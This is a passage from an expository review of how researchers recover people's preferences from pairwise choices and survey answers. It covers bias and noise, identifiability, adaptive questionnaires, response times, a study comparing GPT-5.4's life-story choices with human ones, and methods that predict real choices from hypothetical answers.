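Adding the bias $b$ to the model does not let comparisons alone separate it from the value $v$. Suppose the researcher thinks $b$ is equally likely to be $0 or $4, whatever the value of the commute. Once the answers have established that $v+b$ is $6, the value could be $6 without bias or $2 with it. These two explanations started out equally likely and stay so after any number of answers. The result is no longer falsely certain, but the even split comes entirely from the prior.

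A bias that adds the same $4 to the apparent value of every paid commute cancels when the worker compares two of them. The researcher can then learn how much more the worker would pay to save 20 minutes than to save 10, but not what either saving is worth compared with no change.

Shared bias of this kind is common in surveys on sensitive subjects. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) describes a study by Funk that compared 20 years of Swiss telephone surveys with the results of the votes they asked about. Initiatives that people saw as liberal or prosocial had more support in the surveys than at the ballot box. Funk could detect the bias because she could compare the survey answers with an official count.

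### The scale of utility

Comparisons also leave the scale of utility open. Write $\sigma$ for the size of the noise in a person's answers, so that the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B)/\sigma}}$$

Doubling both $\sigma$ and every utility leaves the fraction in the exponent unchanged, so every answer probability stays the same. Choices identify only the ratio of utility to noise, as Chen and Liu (2026) note in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*.

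This matters less when one of the features is money. The 0.5 in the commute formula is the utility of a dollar divided by the noise, and doubling both leaves it at 0.5. The dollar value of the commute is the utility of the commute divided by the utility of a dollar, so it doesn't depend on the scale either. In practice, that value is the price at which the worker says yes half the time.

Comparing utilities between people is harder. Researchers usually fix the scale by convention, as Chen and Liu do by giving the worst payoff a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. This doesn't show that two people with the same utility for an outcome care about it equally.

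The ratio is also unchanged if we multiply the utilities and $\sigma$ by −1. The negated values describe a person who wants the opposite of what their answers suggest and reliably picks the worse option. Every model in this field excludes such people by requiring $\sigma$ to be positive. This assumption is very reasonable, but no set of answers could confirm it.

### Predicting answers and recovering preferences

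A model can predict a person's answers well without recovering the preferences behind them. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) assume that utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. They work out when it is possible to predict which of two new options the person prefers, and when it is possible to estimate the weights.

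Ge and colleagues begin with passive learning, in which the researcher doesn't choose which pairs the person compares. If people never make mistakes, the number of comparisons needed for accurate prediction grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. With Bradley–Terry noise and an unlucky set of pairs, it can grow exponentially as the researcher demands more accuracy, because every pair is nearly tied and each answer is close to random. They show that prediction becomes efficient again when the pairs are spread out enough for near-ties to be rare. The exponential result is also less serious than it sounds, because their measure counts every wrong prediction equally, even though a wrong prediction about two nearly equal options does little harm.

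Recovering the weights can fail even without noise. If a letting agent only shows people pairs in which one flat is both larger and closer to work, everyone picks that flat. A model can predict every answer perfectly from the first day. But someone who cares only about size gives the same answers as someone who cares only about distance, so no estimate of the weights can be close to right for both, even after a million pairs. The same problem arises in the commute example if an employer offers the shorter commute only for free.

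Noise in people's choices can help identify how much they value each feature. Suppose people choose a flat that is one unit larger, and otherwise identical, 73% of the time, and a flat that is one unit closer 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these shares correspond to utility gaps of 1 and 2, so distance matters twice as much as size. Without noise, both shares would be 100%, and we couldn't tell how the two weights compare. Ge and colleagues extend a result by Zhu and colleagues to show that the weights can be recovered under a broad class of known noise curves, as long as the pairs vary enough across the features. The error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

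All of that extra information comes from the assumed noise curve. If floor plans are harder to read than distances on a map, people will make more mistakes about size. The 73% would partly reflect those mistakes, which the model would count as a weak preference for space.

Choosing the questions removes much of this dependence. In active learning, the researcher can ask someone to choose between a slightly larger flat and a slightly closer one. As in the polyhedral method, each error-free answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. With two features, ten such answers narrow the range about a thousandfold. With $m$ features and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, Ge and colleagues need on the order of $m\log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions.

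For noisy answers, they ask each question many times and take the majority answer. This is efficient in theory, because the number of repeats grows only polynomially, but impractical with people. With two features, standard logistic noise and a tolerated error of 0.1, the bound in their proof implies roughly 19,000 repeats of one question for 95% confidence in its majority answer. The bound is probably loose, and the Bayesian methods described earlier don't work this way. The proof also assumes that the repeats are independent, whereas people remember their earlier answers. A majority vote also doesn't remove a bias that the answers share. For example, the $2 worker accepts a hypothetical charge of $4 about 73% of the time, so the majority answer is incorrectly yes.

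A modest assumption about what people want can also help recover their utility functions. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when a theory allows only one utility function for a given set of preferences, utilities fitted to larger and larger sets of choices may never approach the true one. If the options pay money and people prefer more of it, the estimates do converge for many standard theories of choice under uncertainty.

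Chambers and colleagues also allow for very general kinds of mistakes. Their main requirement is that people pick the option they prefer more often than the other, by a margin that does not shrink to zero. The $2 worker breaks this requirement at a price of $4, where they usually pick the option they like less.

### Varied questions and response error

Chen and Liu study how errors affect estimates of a person's attitude to risk. Their method uses people's choices between gambles to estimate both the utility of each payoff and the size of the noise. It assumes that utility rises with money and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, which rules out a taste for risk. They cite evidence that people make the same choice between gambles only about 75–85% of the time when asked again, so the noise is substantial.

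Whether more answers help depends on how varied the questions are. Suppose the only payoffs are $0, $50 and $100, the utility of $0 is set to 0, and utility is measured in units of noise. A person who takes a sure $50 over a coin flip for $100 on 73% of occasions reveals that

$$u(50) - 0.5\,u(100) = 1$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. The $50 could be worth anywhere from just over 50% to 100% as much as the $100, and asking the same question again will not narrow the range. Asking the person to choose between a sure $50 and an 80% chance of $100 gives a second equation. If the person is indifferent between these, $50 is worth 80% as much as $100.

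Chen and Liu prove a general version of this. With $N$ distinct payoffs and $K$ sufficiently varied comparisons, the error in the estimated utilities is on the order of $\sqrt{N/K}$. If the questions repeat one another, the error may never reach zero. Estimating utility in finer detail therefore requires the number of questions to grow faster than the number of payoffs. Chen and Liu suggest adding one new payoff in each round and asking a full set of varied questions about the payoffs already in use.

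They also use the estimated utility to choose an investment portfolio, and show that the choice is robust, in a probabilistic sense, to errors in the answers and in the estimate. But they model response errors as independent random draws from the same distribution, so the result covers $\varepsilon$ and not $b$. If imaginary stakes make someone bolder on every question, the estimated utility will probably understate their risk aversion, making the portfolio too risky.

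The restrictions on utility can also make the method treat a preference as an error. Consider a gambler who always takes a fair bet over a sure payment with the same average. These choices are consistent, but no utility that Chen and Liu allow ranks the bets above the payments. Under their condition for when no allowed utility can explain the choices, the method would set the noise to infinity and treat the gambler as choosing at random. They say the assumption about risk can be dropped, which would let the method recover a taste for gambling from the same choices.

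### When no Bradley–Terry score fits

So far the Bradley–Terry model, or something close to it, has been correct. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, ask when a set of comparisons fits the model at all. Their condition is that each option has some positive strength $h$ such that, for every pair that people compare,

$$\frac{P(\text{A over B})}{P(\text{B over A})} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

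The score of an option is then the logarithm of its strength, so the odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people choose A over B 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. If they also choose B over C 73% of the time, the odds of choosing A over C under this model must be about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. If people choose A over C only half the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. This can happen because people attend to different features in different pairs, or because the data combine answers from people with different tastes.

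Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry score always fits if the winning and losing options in each comparison are independent draws from two separate pools. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in the winning pool to its frequency in the losing pool. The model may not fit if the winner depends on the loser, as when someone writes a weak answer and then edits it into a better one.

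When the model does not fit, the usual training method still returns a set of scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, these are the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the observed ones. Pairs that people compare more often get more weight, so the scores depend on which pairs the researcher collected. The table applies this to the example above.

| Comparison | Actual share | Fitted share, all pairs equally common | Fitted share, A–C pairs a tenth as common |
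|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 58% | 70% |
| B over C | 73% | 58% | 70% |
| A over C | 50% | 65% | 84% |

Both fitted columns use the same people and the same answers, and differ only in how often those people compared A with C. That difference raises the fitted advantage of A over C from moderate to large. Neither figure is close to the actual even split.

More comparisons cannot eliminate the error that arises when no score fits the preferences exactly. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of preferences so that no score could fit them exactly, but kept the closest score the same. They then increased the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for preferences that fit the model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the altered preferences. Part of the remaining error for the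 altered preferences would persist however many comparisons were added.

The comparisons also have to connect the options. If people compare curries with curries and cakes with cakes, but never a curry with a cake, the researcher can add the same amount to every cake's score without changing the predictions for those comparisons. The problem is milder when a few comparisons link the two groups, but small errors in those few can still shift the scores of a whole group relative to the other.

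But a good fit doesn't show that the scores are right. The $2 worker's answers fit the model exactly, even though the scores include the bias. Checks like the odds rule can detect when no single scale underlies the answers, but not when the scale is shifted.

### What response times add

Most of these results assume that the researcher knows the shape of the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that choices cannot reveal a preference without some assumption about the noise, and that data on how long people take to choose can replace that assumption.

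Suppose someone chooses between A and B on 100 occasions. On 60 of them A feels slightly better, by 1 unit, and on the other 40 B feels much better, by 3 units. The person picks A 60% of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 units in favour of B. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices would give A the higher utility, because it assumes symmetric noise. Repeating the choice more times would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

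Response times help because people tend to decide faster when one option feels much better than the other. In the example, choices of A would be slow and choices of B quick, which is a sign that the 60% is misleading.

The method turns this into a test. Let $D$ be how much better A feels than B on a given occasion. Its average can be written as

$$E[D] = \int_0^\infty \big[P(D>g) - P(D<-g)\big]\,dg$$

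If larger gaps always produce faster choices, each gap $g$ corresponds to some time $t$. The share of occasions on which the person picks A within $t$ seconds then equals $P(D>g)$, and the share for B equals $P(D<-g)$. So if the person has chosen A at least as often as B by every cut-off time, the term in brackets is never negative, and the person cannot prefer B on average. The researcher doesn't need to know the shape of the noise or the exact relation between gaps and times.

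The test sometimes gives no answer. If the 60 choices of A take five seconds each and the 40 choices of B take two, B is ahead after three seconds and A is ahead after six, so neither option passes at every cut-off. If the A choices take two seconds and the B choices five, A passes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also show that, with the further assumption that the noise is symmetric, response times can reveal which option a person prefers in a pair they have never faced. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, response times can be used to predict how often the person will choose each option.

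The original method needs one person to make the same choice many times, which is impractical in most surveys. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani adapt it to surveys in which many people each answer once. This version assumes that utilities are comparable between people, because it averages over the group. They first tested it on questions with known or uncontroversial answers, such as which of two lines is longer, and it gave the expected results. They then surveyed a representative sample of the UK population on subjects such as inequality and gender discrimination. For almost 40% of the questions, the method contradicted a statistically significant result based on the answers alone. On several of these questions, people may have felt pressure to give a respectable answer.

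Those disagreements are useful warnings, but there was no independent measure of what the respondents really thought. Response times also depend on other things, such as age. Older people may answer more slowly, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani advise researchers to adjust for such differences when comparing groups.

The method also handles only some kinds of bias. It works for social pressure in Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's model because the pressure skews the distribution of felt differences but leaves its average at the group's true preference. But if the hypothetical setting makes every offer feel $4 better to the $2 worker, the worker will decide as quickly as someone who really values the commute at $6, and response times will support the wrong answer. Response times could reveal the bias only if it affected choices and times differently, for example if people hesitated before giving an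 answer they didn't believe.

### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann make the most general version of the argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions, with whatever biases and mistakes the person has. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The observer in their proof already knows what the person would do in every situation, so better predictions would not remove the difficulty.

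The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Some absurd explanations turn out to be among the simplest:

- The worker wants nothing at all, and the planner just produces the observed answers.
- The worker is perfectly rational and wants only to give exactly those answers.
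- The worker wants to avoid giving those answers, and always does the worst possible thing.

The proof starts from the sensible explanation, whatever it is. It takes very little extra code to run its planner on its reward and produce the behaviour, and only a little more to build any of the absurd explanations from that behaviour. The absurd explanations can therefore be at most slightly longer than the sensible one. Reversing both the reward and the planner also adds almost no code, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. This generalizes the earlier multiplication by −1.

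Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify each bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle which choices count as mistakes, which people disagree about. Unlike their earlier proof, this argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The proof is also limited, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann dismiss such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

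It is still possible to learn what people want. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and they hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be enough. The results above partly support that hope. Assuming that people want more money rules out all three absurd explanations, because the worker doesn't care about money in any of them. Assuming only that people usually pick what they like better rules out the worker who always does the worst possible thing, but not the one who wants only to give exactly those answers. Together, the two assumptions make recovery possible in many settings.

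Such general assumptions still don't resolve the case of the $2 worker, because a $4 exaggeration is neither absurd nor rare. Outside data can resolve it if real choices are unbiased and as noisy as stated ones. Under those conditions, if the same worker accepts a real $4 charge 27% of the time instead of 73%, the bias is $4. Offering several real prices would test whether the noise is the same, but we would still have to assume that real choices are unbiased, because they are also behaviour and can differ from preferences.

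## Tests against simulated respondents and further survey answers

Researchers usually test an adaptive questionnaire on simulated respondents, checking how closely it recovers their known utilities, or on real people, checking how well its estimates predict their answers to further questions. Adaptive questionnaires do well in both kinds of test, although the gains shrink when answers are very noisy. But neither test would identify the $2 worker from the commute example, who answers every question as if the shorter commute were worth $6.

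### Simulated respondents

According to the summary on Drake's web page, *Research and Software*, Drake and colleagues show that BACE's estimates converge significantly faster than estimates from randomly generated questions. A convergence rate describes how quickly the error shrinks as the number of questions grows. It doesn't give the size of the error after ten questions or the number of questions the method would save.

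Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, simulated people choosing between foods. They used about 960,000 public judgements of similarity to place 10,000 foods on a map, with similar foods close together. Each simulated person had an ideal point on the map, which the questionnaire was meant to find, and tended to pick whichever food was closer to it.

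Over 80 questions, choosing pairs by information gain located the ideal point much more accurately than choosing them at random. Two approximations to information gain, one of them much quicker to compute, did about as well. Random questions did better than two earlier adaptive methods that don't account for noise when choosing questions, probably because Canal and colleagues used a model of noise to interpret the answers to the random questions. Part of the benefit of a Bayesian questionnaire therefore comes from how researchers interpret the answers, and they can get that part without adaptive questions.

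They also prove a limit on how fast any method can learn. Each answer gives at most one bit of information, and halving the typical error takes one bit per dimension, so the error can at best halve every four questions on a map with four dimensions and every seven questions on a map with seven. Noise slows learning further.

In a further test, the simulated people's errors did not match the questionnaire's model. The model used logistic noise, but the simulated answers had normal noise, and their reliability depended on the distance between the two foods in a different way than in the model. The estimates became less accurate, but the methods ranked in the same order. The information-based methods also did better in a harder version that Canal and colleagues ran with seven dimensions and 40 questions. This is reassuring for researchers who are unsure of their noise model, but both kinds of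 noise average to zero. If every simulated person had overstated how much they liked salad, the questionnaire would have converged on the wrong point.

*Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design* (Imai and Camerer, 2016) tests the edge-cutting rule used in BROAD on choices about when to receive money. In each question, a person divides 100 tokens between an earlier and a later date, and a token usually pays more at the later date. The answers depend on how steeply the person discounts the future, whether they give extra weight to money available today, and how quickly additional money loses its value to them. The questionnaire allows for 175 combinations of these traits.

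For each combination, Imai and Camerer simulated 100 questionnaires of 45 questions, taking that combination as the truth. The adaptive questions identified the true combination more often than a fixed list or random questions did. But when choices were noisy, the adaptive method picked the wrong combination more than half the time for some of the simulated people. All three methods performed poorly for simulated people for whom additional money quickly loses its value.

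Noise can also remove the advantage of adaptive questions. *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires* (Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, 2008) presents a method that penalizes extreme estimates of what a product's features are worth, so that one wrong answer cannot pull the estimate too far. The paper compares it with the original polyhedral method, which never recovers from a wrong answer, and with two kinds of questionnaire that do not adapt to the individual. Each simulated buyer answered 16 questions.

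With the most accurate way of estimating utilities, the new method did 11.9% better than the polyhedral method when answers were noisy, and 2.9% better when they were more accurate. Both adaptive methods beat both non-adaptive questionnaires when answers were accurate. When answers were noisy, the new method beat both non-adaptive questionnaires in only three of six comparisons. It did worst against them when buyers also had similar tastes, because one well-designed questionnaire then suits nearly everyone.

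### Real respondents

Imai and Camerer also tried their method on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers answered 20 hypothetical questions for a flat fee of $3. After five adaptive questions, an average of 15 of the 175 combinations still had a probability above 1%. After five fixed or random questions, the average was 28, and it took ten questions to reduce it to 15.

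The adaptive method is faster because it avoids questions with predictable answers. Nearly half of all responses put every token on a single date. If someone puts everything on the later date several times in a row, the questions reveal little about how patient that person is. A fixed list does not adjust, whereas the adaptive method changes the exchange rate until the person switches. Imai and Camerer conclude that the method is about twice as fast, and that the advantage is largest in questionnaires of about five to ten questions.

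This measures how quickly the posterior narrows, not whether it narrows around the correct values. Instead of estimating how noisy the workers' answers were, Imai and Camerer set the noise in advance to the lowest level their software could handle. When a model assumes hardly any mistakes, every answer counts as strong evidence, so the posterior narrows quickly even if people are careless. For a quarter of the workers who received adaptive questions, the standard deviation of one trait ended up below $2 \times 10^{-14}$, although the values considered for that trait ran from 0.77 to 0.98. Twenty answers cannot justify that much certainty about a person, but the comparison between methods may still hold, since all three used the same assumption.

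In the experiment with six theories of risky choice, *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* reports that 30 choices, a small number for testing six theories, were enough to classify most participants reliably as following either expected value or one of two versions of prospect theory. But the classification is based on those same 30 choices. It shows that one theory on the list fits a person's answers better than the other five, which could happen even if the person follows none of them.

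A stronger test is to leave some answers out of the estimates. Abernethy and colleagues recruited 500 people from an online panel and assigned 125 to each of the four kinds of questionnaire from their simulations. Everyone answered 16 questions about digital cameras, choosing each time from four cameras that differed in price, resolution, battery life, zoom and size. They then answered four more questions, which were not used in the estimates, and, after an unrelated task, ranked six new cameras.

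The researchers checked how often the estimates predicted the four held-out choices, how closely they matched the ranking, and how often they predicted the camera ranked first. They applied each measure to short and long questionnaires and to the mean and median respondent, which gives 12 comparisons. The new adaptive method came first in eight. It was never significantly worse than any other questionnaire, and it was significantly better than each of them on at least one measure. The advantage is modest but real, though the 12 comparisons are not independent because they use the same 500 people.

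Held-out questions guard against fitting the noise in the first 16 answers, because the noise in the next four is different, but they don't guard against hypothetical bias, which affects all 20. Suppose a better zoom is worth $60 to someone who gives price only half as much weight in a survey, where they don't have to pay. The zoom will then seem to be worth $120. The model will predict that this person accepts a $100 upgrade, and they will accept it in a held-out question but refuse it in a shop.

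### Choices, bids and asking prices

The kind of question matters as well as the way questions are chosen. Hey, Morone and Schmidt (2007), in *Noise and Bias in Eliciting Preferences*, estimated the noise and bias in four kinds of question about gambles. Their 24 participants came to a laboratory at the University of York on five days and judged the same 56 gambles, with prizes of up to £40, using each kind of question. At the end, each participant played out one randomly selected question for real money, and average earnings were £34.17.

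| Method | What participants did | Noise | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Picked the gamble they preferred from a pair | Lowest | Treated as zero |
| Becker–DeGroot–Marschak | Stated the sum of money worth as much to them as the gamble | Second lowest | Small for most people |
| Asking price | Offered to sell the gamble in an auction | Second highest | No clear tendency to ask too much |
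| Bid | Offered to buy the gamble in an auction | Highest | Largest, with most people bidding too little |

The rules gave participants a reason to be truthful. In the buying auction, for example, the highest bidder paid only the second-highest bid, so bidding low couldn't reduce the price they paid and could only make them miss out on buying the gamble. Participants underbid anyway, so real money does not remove every bias. The differences in noise between bids, asking prices and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method were not statistically significant, but pairwise choice was clearly less noisy than bidding.

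Pairwise choices were less noisy than bids, even though the noise in a choice affects the difference in value between two gambles and the noise in a bid affects the value of only one. If people chose by pricing each gamble separately and comparing the prices, the errors would combine and make choices about 40% noisier than bids. The result suggests that people find comparing two options easier than pricing either one.

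Both faults matter when choosing a method, and their relative importance depends on how many questions the researcher can ask. If a method has bias $b$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error of an average of $n$ answers is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose one method has no bias but noise of £4, and another has a bias of £3 and noise of £2. For a single answer, the biased method has the smaller mean squared error, 13 compared with 16. Averaging four answers reduces its error to 10, but reduces the unbiased method's error to 4. Adaptive questionnaires pool many answers, so a method with low bias suits them even if each answer provides little information.

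The York data showed no such trade-off, because pairwise choice had the lowest noise and, by assumption, no bias. Hey and colleagues had estimated a bias for pairwise choice and found it significant for none of the participants, so they used pairwise choice as the standard for judging the other methods. That is reasonable for gambles with real payoffs, but it means that "bias" here is a departure from what people chose, and the comparison would not have detected anything that distorted both choices and bids.

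The 2007 working version of *Noise and bias in eliciting preferences* (Hey, Morone and Schmidt, 2009) suggests that economists may do better to use pairwise choice. The published version adds a second theory of choice and concludes, more cautiously, that researchers should use elicited preferences only in the context in which they elicited them. This conclusion counts against using survey answers of any kind to predict purchases without a check.

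Noise and bias are harder to separate than the formula implies. Hey and colleagues assume that errors are symmetric, but someone who values a gamble at £39 has little room to overstate it when the top prize is £40, and plenty of room to understate it. Random mistakes would then lower the average answer and look like a bias. *Noise and Bias*, the abstract of a 2026 talk, notes that some well-known anomalies in economic decisions might come from regularities in the noise. The experiments it describes suggest that neither imprecise thinking alone nor a mixture of mental shortcuts explains the patterns.

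### Choices between whole lives

A language model can also predict survey answers without a questionnaire. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave people and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The human choices were hypothetical, since no one can actually choose between completed lives.

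The stories came from 28 templates, each a few paragraphs long. In one, a folk musician tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers randomly varied income, age at death, year of death, and whether the story mentioned hardship at work or good health. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices made in the spring of 2025 by 2,907 Americans, weighted to resemble the adult population. The researchers also told GPT-5.4 that it was an adult American and recorded its choices with and without a chance to reason first. They did this before the human results were public, so its choices could not have been based on them.

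Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and about 68% when it reasoned first.

One person's answers predict another's poorly, which makes this result less surprising. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answer at random about 30% of the time and that, in an average pair, 80% of people really prefer one story and 20% the other. Because some answers are random, only 71% pick the more popular story. Two people then agree about 59% of the time, while a predictor that always names the more popular story is right 71% of the time. A summary of many other people's answers would predict better than a single person for the same reason.

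GPT-5.4 follows the majority's preference an estimated 86% of the time without reasoning and 92% with it, though the margins of error are so wide that neither figure differs significantly from 100%. The model seems able to predict the typical American's choice but not a particular person's. Giving it a participant's age, gender, family situation and answers to eight questions about attitudes did not meaningfully improve the results.

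Abdel Haq and colleagues then estimated how much income each feature of a life was worth. The table below shows the ratio of GPT-5.4's valuations to the participants', calculated from the paper's reported coefficients. A ratio of 1 means that the two valuations were equal.

| Feature, valued in income | Participants | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 1 | 1.45 | 2.27 |
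| Hardship at work | 1 | 0.69 | 1.75 |

GPT-5.4's immediate answers are not significantly different from the human ones, but the match is rough because the estimate may be 45% too high. After reasoning, the model valued a longer life at more than twice what people did, a significant difference. Reasoning thus made the model better at predicting choices but worse at matching the rate at which people trade income for years of life. The human answers on good health and year of birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

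The match was closer for everything else in a story, such as family, career and friendships. Across the 28 templates, the human valuations explained 84% of the variation in the model's immediate valuations and 58% of the variation in its valuations after reasoning.

Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest using a model's answers as the prior in a Bayesian analysis. The questionnaire would then start from a reasonable guess about the typical person, so it could need fewer questions. If that guess overvalues a long life by 45%, the person's own answers will gradually correct it, but they will not correct a mistake that the person and the model both make.

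Such shared mistakes are quite possible because GPT-5.4 learned from what people write about their lives and from human feedback. If people play down money when none is at stake, they probably do so in essays and obituaries as well as in surveys. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model recovers preferences or reproduces people's biases. They propose testing it on problems where people's errors are already known.

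### Biases that affect only some answers

Survey answers can reveal a bias when it affects some of them more than others. The York participants' low bids were noticeable because the same people had also chosen between the same gambles. In the life-stories study, the stories appeared in random order, which showed that people's choices depended partly on which story came first. Order affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as strongly, and in the opposite direction.

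Hypothetical bias is harder to detect because a hypothetical survey has no paid answers to compare with. Imai and Camerer found that the median worker gave almost no extra weight to money available today, although several studies have found that people favor immediate money. They suggest that imaginary money may not be tempting enough to produce the effect. The adaptive, fixed and random questions all gave similar typical values, but neither this agreement nor the method's precision can rule out hypothetical bias, since none of the workers stood to receive the money. The estimate may still be right, because Imai and Camerer cite other research in which hypothetical and paid choices about time gave similar results.

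Some conclusions hold even if every answer is biased by the same amount. Drake and colleagues, for example, found that the amount workers would pay for workplace flexibility varies little with their wages. If all workers exaggerate by the same amount, their true valuations are lower but vary just as little. But low-paid workers might exaggerate more, because they have tighter budgets, which are easy to forget in a survey. In that case, the amount workers would really pay rises with their wages, and the survey would not show it.

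## Models trained to predict real choices from hypothetical answers

Hypothetical answers can be useful even when they are wrong, if their errors follow a regular pattern. A researcher who has real choices for some options can work out how the answers relate to those choices, then use that relation to predict choices nobody has observed. *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations* (Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues, 2021) develops a general method for doing this and tests it on snack purchases and small loans.

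Averaged over 189 snacks, 39% of participants said they would buy at 25 cents and 23% said they would buy at 75 cents. In a separate group making real purchase decisions, 28% bought at 25 cents and 20% bought at 75 cents. The higher price therefore reduced hypothetical demand by about 16 percentage points but real demand by only 7.5.

Suppose a shop has always charged 75 cents for its snacks and wants to know how much more it would sell at 25. It knows from its records how often people buy each snack at 75 cents, and from a survey how often they say they would buy each one at either price. Across its snacks, real demand is about 5 points higher for every extra 10 points of hypothetical demand. Hypothetical demand is 16 points higher at 25 cents than at 75, so the shop should expect real demand to rise by about 8 points, compared with an actual difference of 7.5.

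The shop can predict sales at 25 cents without data on real purchases at that price. It compares snacks to learn how much real sales differ for a given difference in people's answers, then applies the same ratio to the difference in answers between prices.

### The method step by step

Bernheim and colleagues group choices by setting, such as a snack, a loan request or a US state. The treatment is the condition whose effect the researcher wants to measure, here the higher price. For setting $j$, let $Y_j(1)$ be the share of people who actually choose the option with the treatment, and $Y_j(0)$ the share who choose it without. The researcher observes only one of these shares. Let $H_j(1)$ and $H_j(0)$ be summaries of the survey answers with and without the treatment, such as the share who say they would buy. The researcher can collect both summaries, since respondents can consider an imaginary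 price as easily as the current one.

1. Survey respondents answer questions about every setting, with and without the treatment.
2. The researcher regresses real choices on the answers for the condition that actually held. If $W_j$ is 1 for settings with the treatment and 0 for the others, the linear version is
$$Y_j(W_j) = H_j(W_j)\,\beta + \varepsilon_j$$
3. The researcher uses the estimated $\hat\beta$ to predict choices under both conditions in every setting, and averages the difference:
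$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar H(1) - \bar H(0)\big)\,\hat\beta$$

Here $\bar H(1)$ and $\bar H(0)$ are averages over all settings. $H$ normally includes a constant, which cancels in the last step, so overstating every answer by the same amount doesn't affect the result. The slope $\hat\beta$ corrects for answers that exaggerate differences.

Both adjustments are necessary. In the snack data, hypothetical answers overstated average demand by 28% but made the effect of price look more than twice as large as it was. Halving every answer would get the price effect about right, but it would predict that 20% of people buy at 25 cents and 12% at 75 cents. The actual shares were 28% and 20%.

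The regression does not include the treatment. All the settings, treated or not, help to estimate the same $\beta$, so the estimate can be precise even if the treatment is rare. If half the snacks were randomly assigned to each price, comparing the two halves would take more than 800 snacks to match the precision that this method reached with 189, although the method's greater precision came with a small bias.

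Different people should answer the survey and make the real choices, because someone who does both may try to be consistent. Separate groups also let the researcher ask many kinds of question. Bernheim and colleagues asked some groups how tempting each snack was, how much they would regret eating it, and what others would think of them for eating it. The researchers expected people to give more weight to health and to others' opinions of them when answering a survey than when about to eat. If so, these ratings help predict which snacks will have the most exaggerated survey answers.

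A long list of ratings creates a statistical problem. The snack survey produced about 45 variables. With all their squares and pairwise products there are more than a thousand, far too many for an ordinary regression on 189 snacks. For such cases the researchers use LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta_{\text{lasso}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_j \big(Y_j - Z_j\beta\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

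$Z_j$ contains the answers, their squares, and their products, and a larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty. LASSO sets many coefficients to exactly zero, which reduces overfitting. But it also shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so it tends to understate how strongly choices vary with the answers.

Residual balancing, a technique from Athey, Imbens and Wager, adds back what the shrinkage removed:

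$$\hat\tau = \big(\bar Z(1)-\bar Z(0)\big)\hat\beta_{\text{lasso}} + \sum_j \big(\gamma^t_j - \gamma^c_j\big)\big(Y_j - Z_j\hat\beta_{\text{lasso}}\big)$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ select observed settings whose answers resemble the average answers with the treatment, and the weights $\gamma^c$ select those whose answers resemble the average answers without it. The second term is the difference between the model's errors in these two groups.

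Suppose the right slope is 0.5 but LASSO shrinks it to 0.4. A 16-point fall in hypothetical demand then gives a predicted fall of 6.4 points instead of 8. Among the snacks it was fitted to, the shrunken model also predicts too many sales for unpopular snacks and too few for popular ones. Its errors differ by 1.6 points between snacks whose hypothetical demand differs by 16 points. Adding this 1.6 to the estimated 6.4 restores the full 8. The technique also caps each weight, so with 189 snacks, no snack can count for more than about 3% of a weighted average.

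### What the method assumes

The method does not need hypothetical answers to be accurate, but it makes several other demands.

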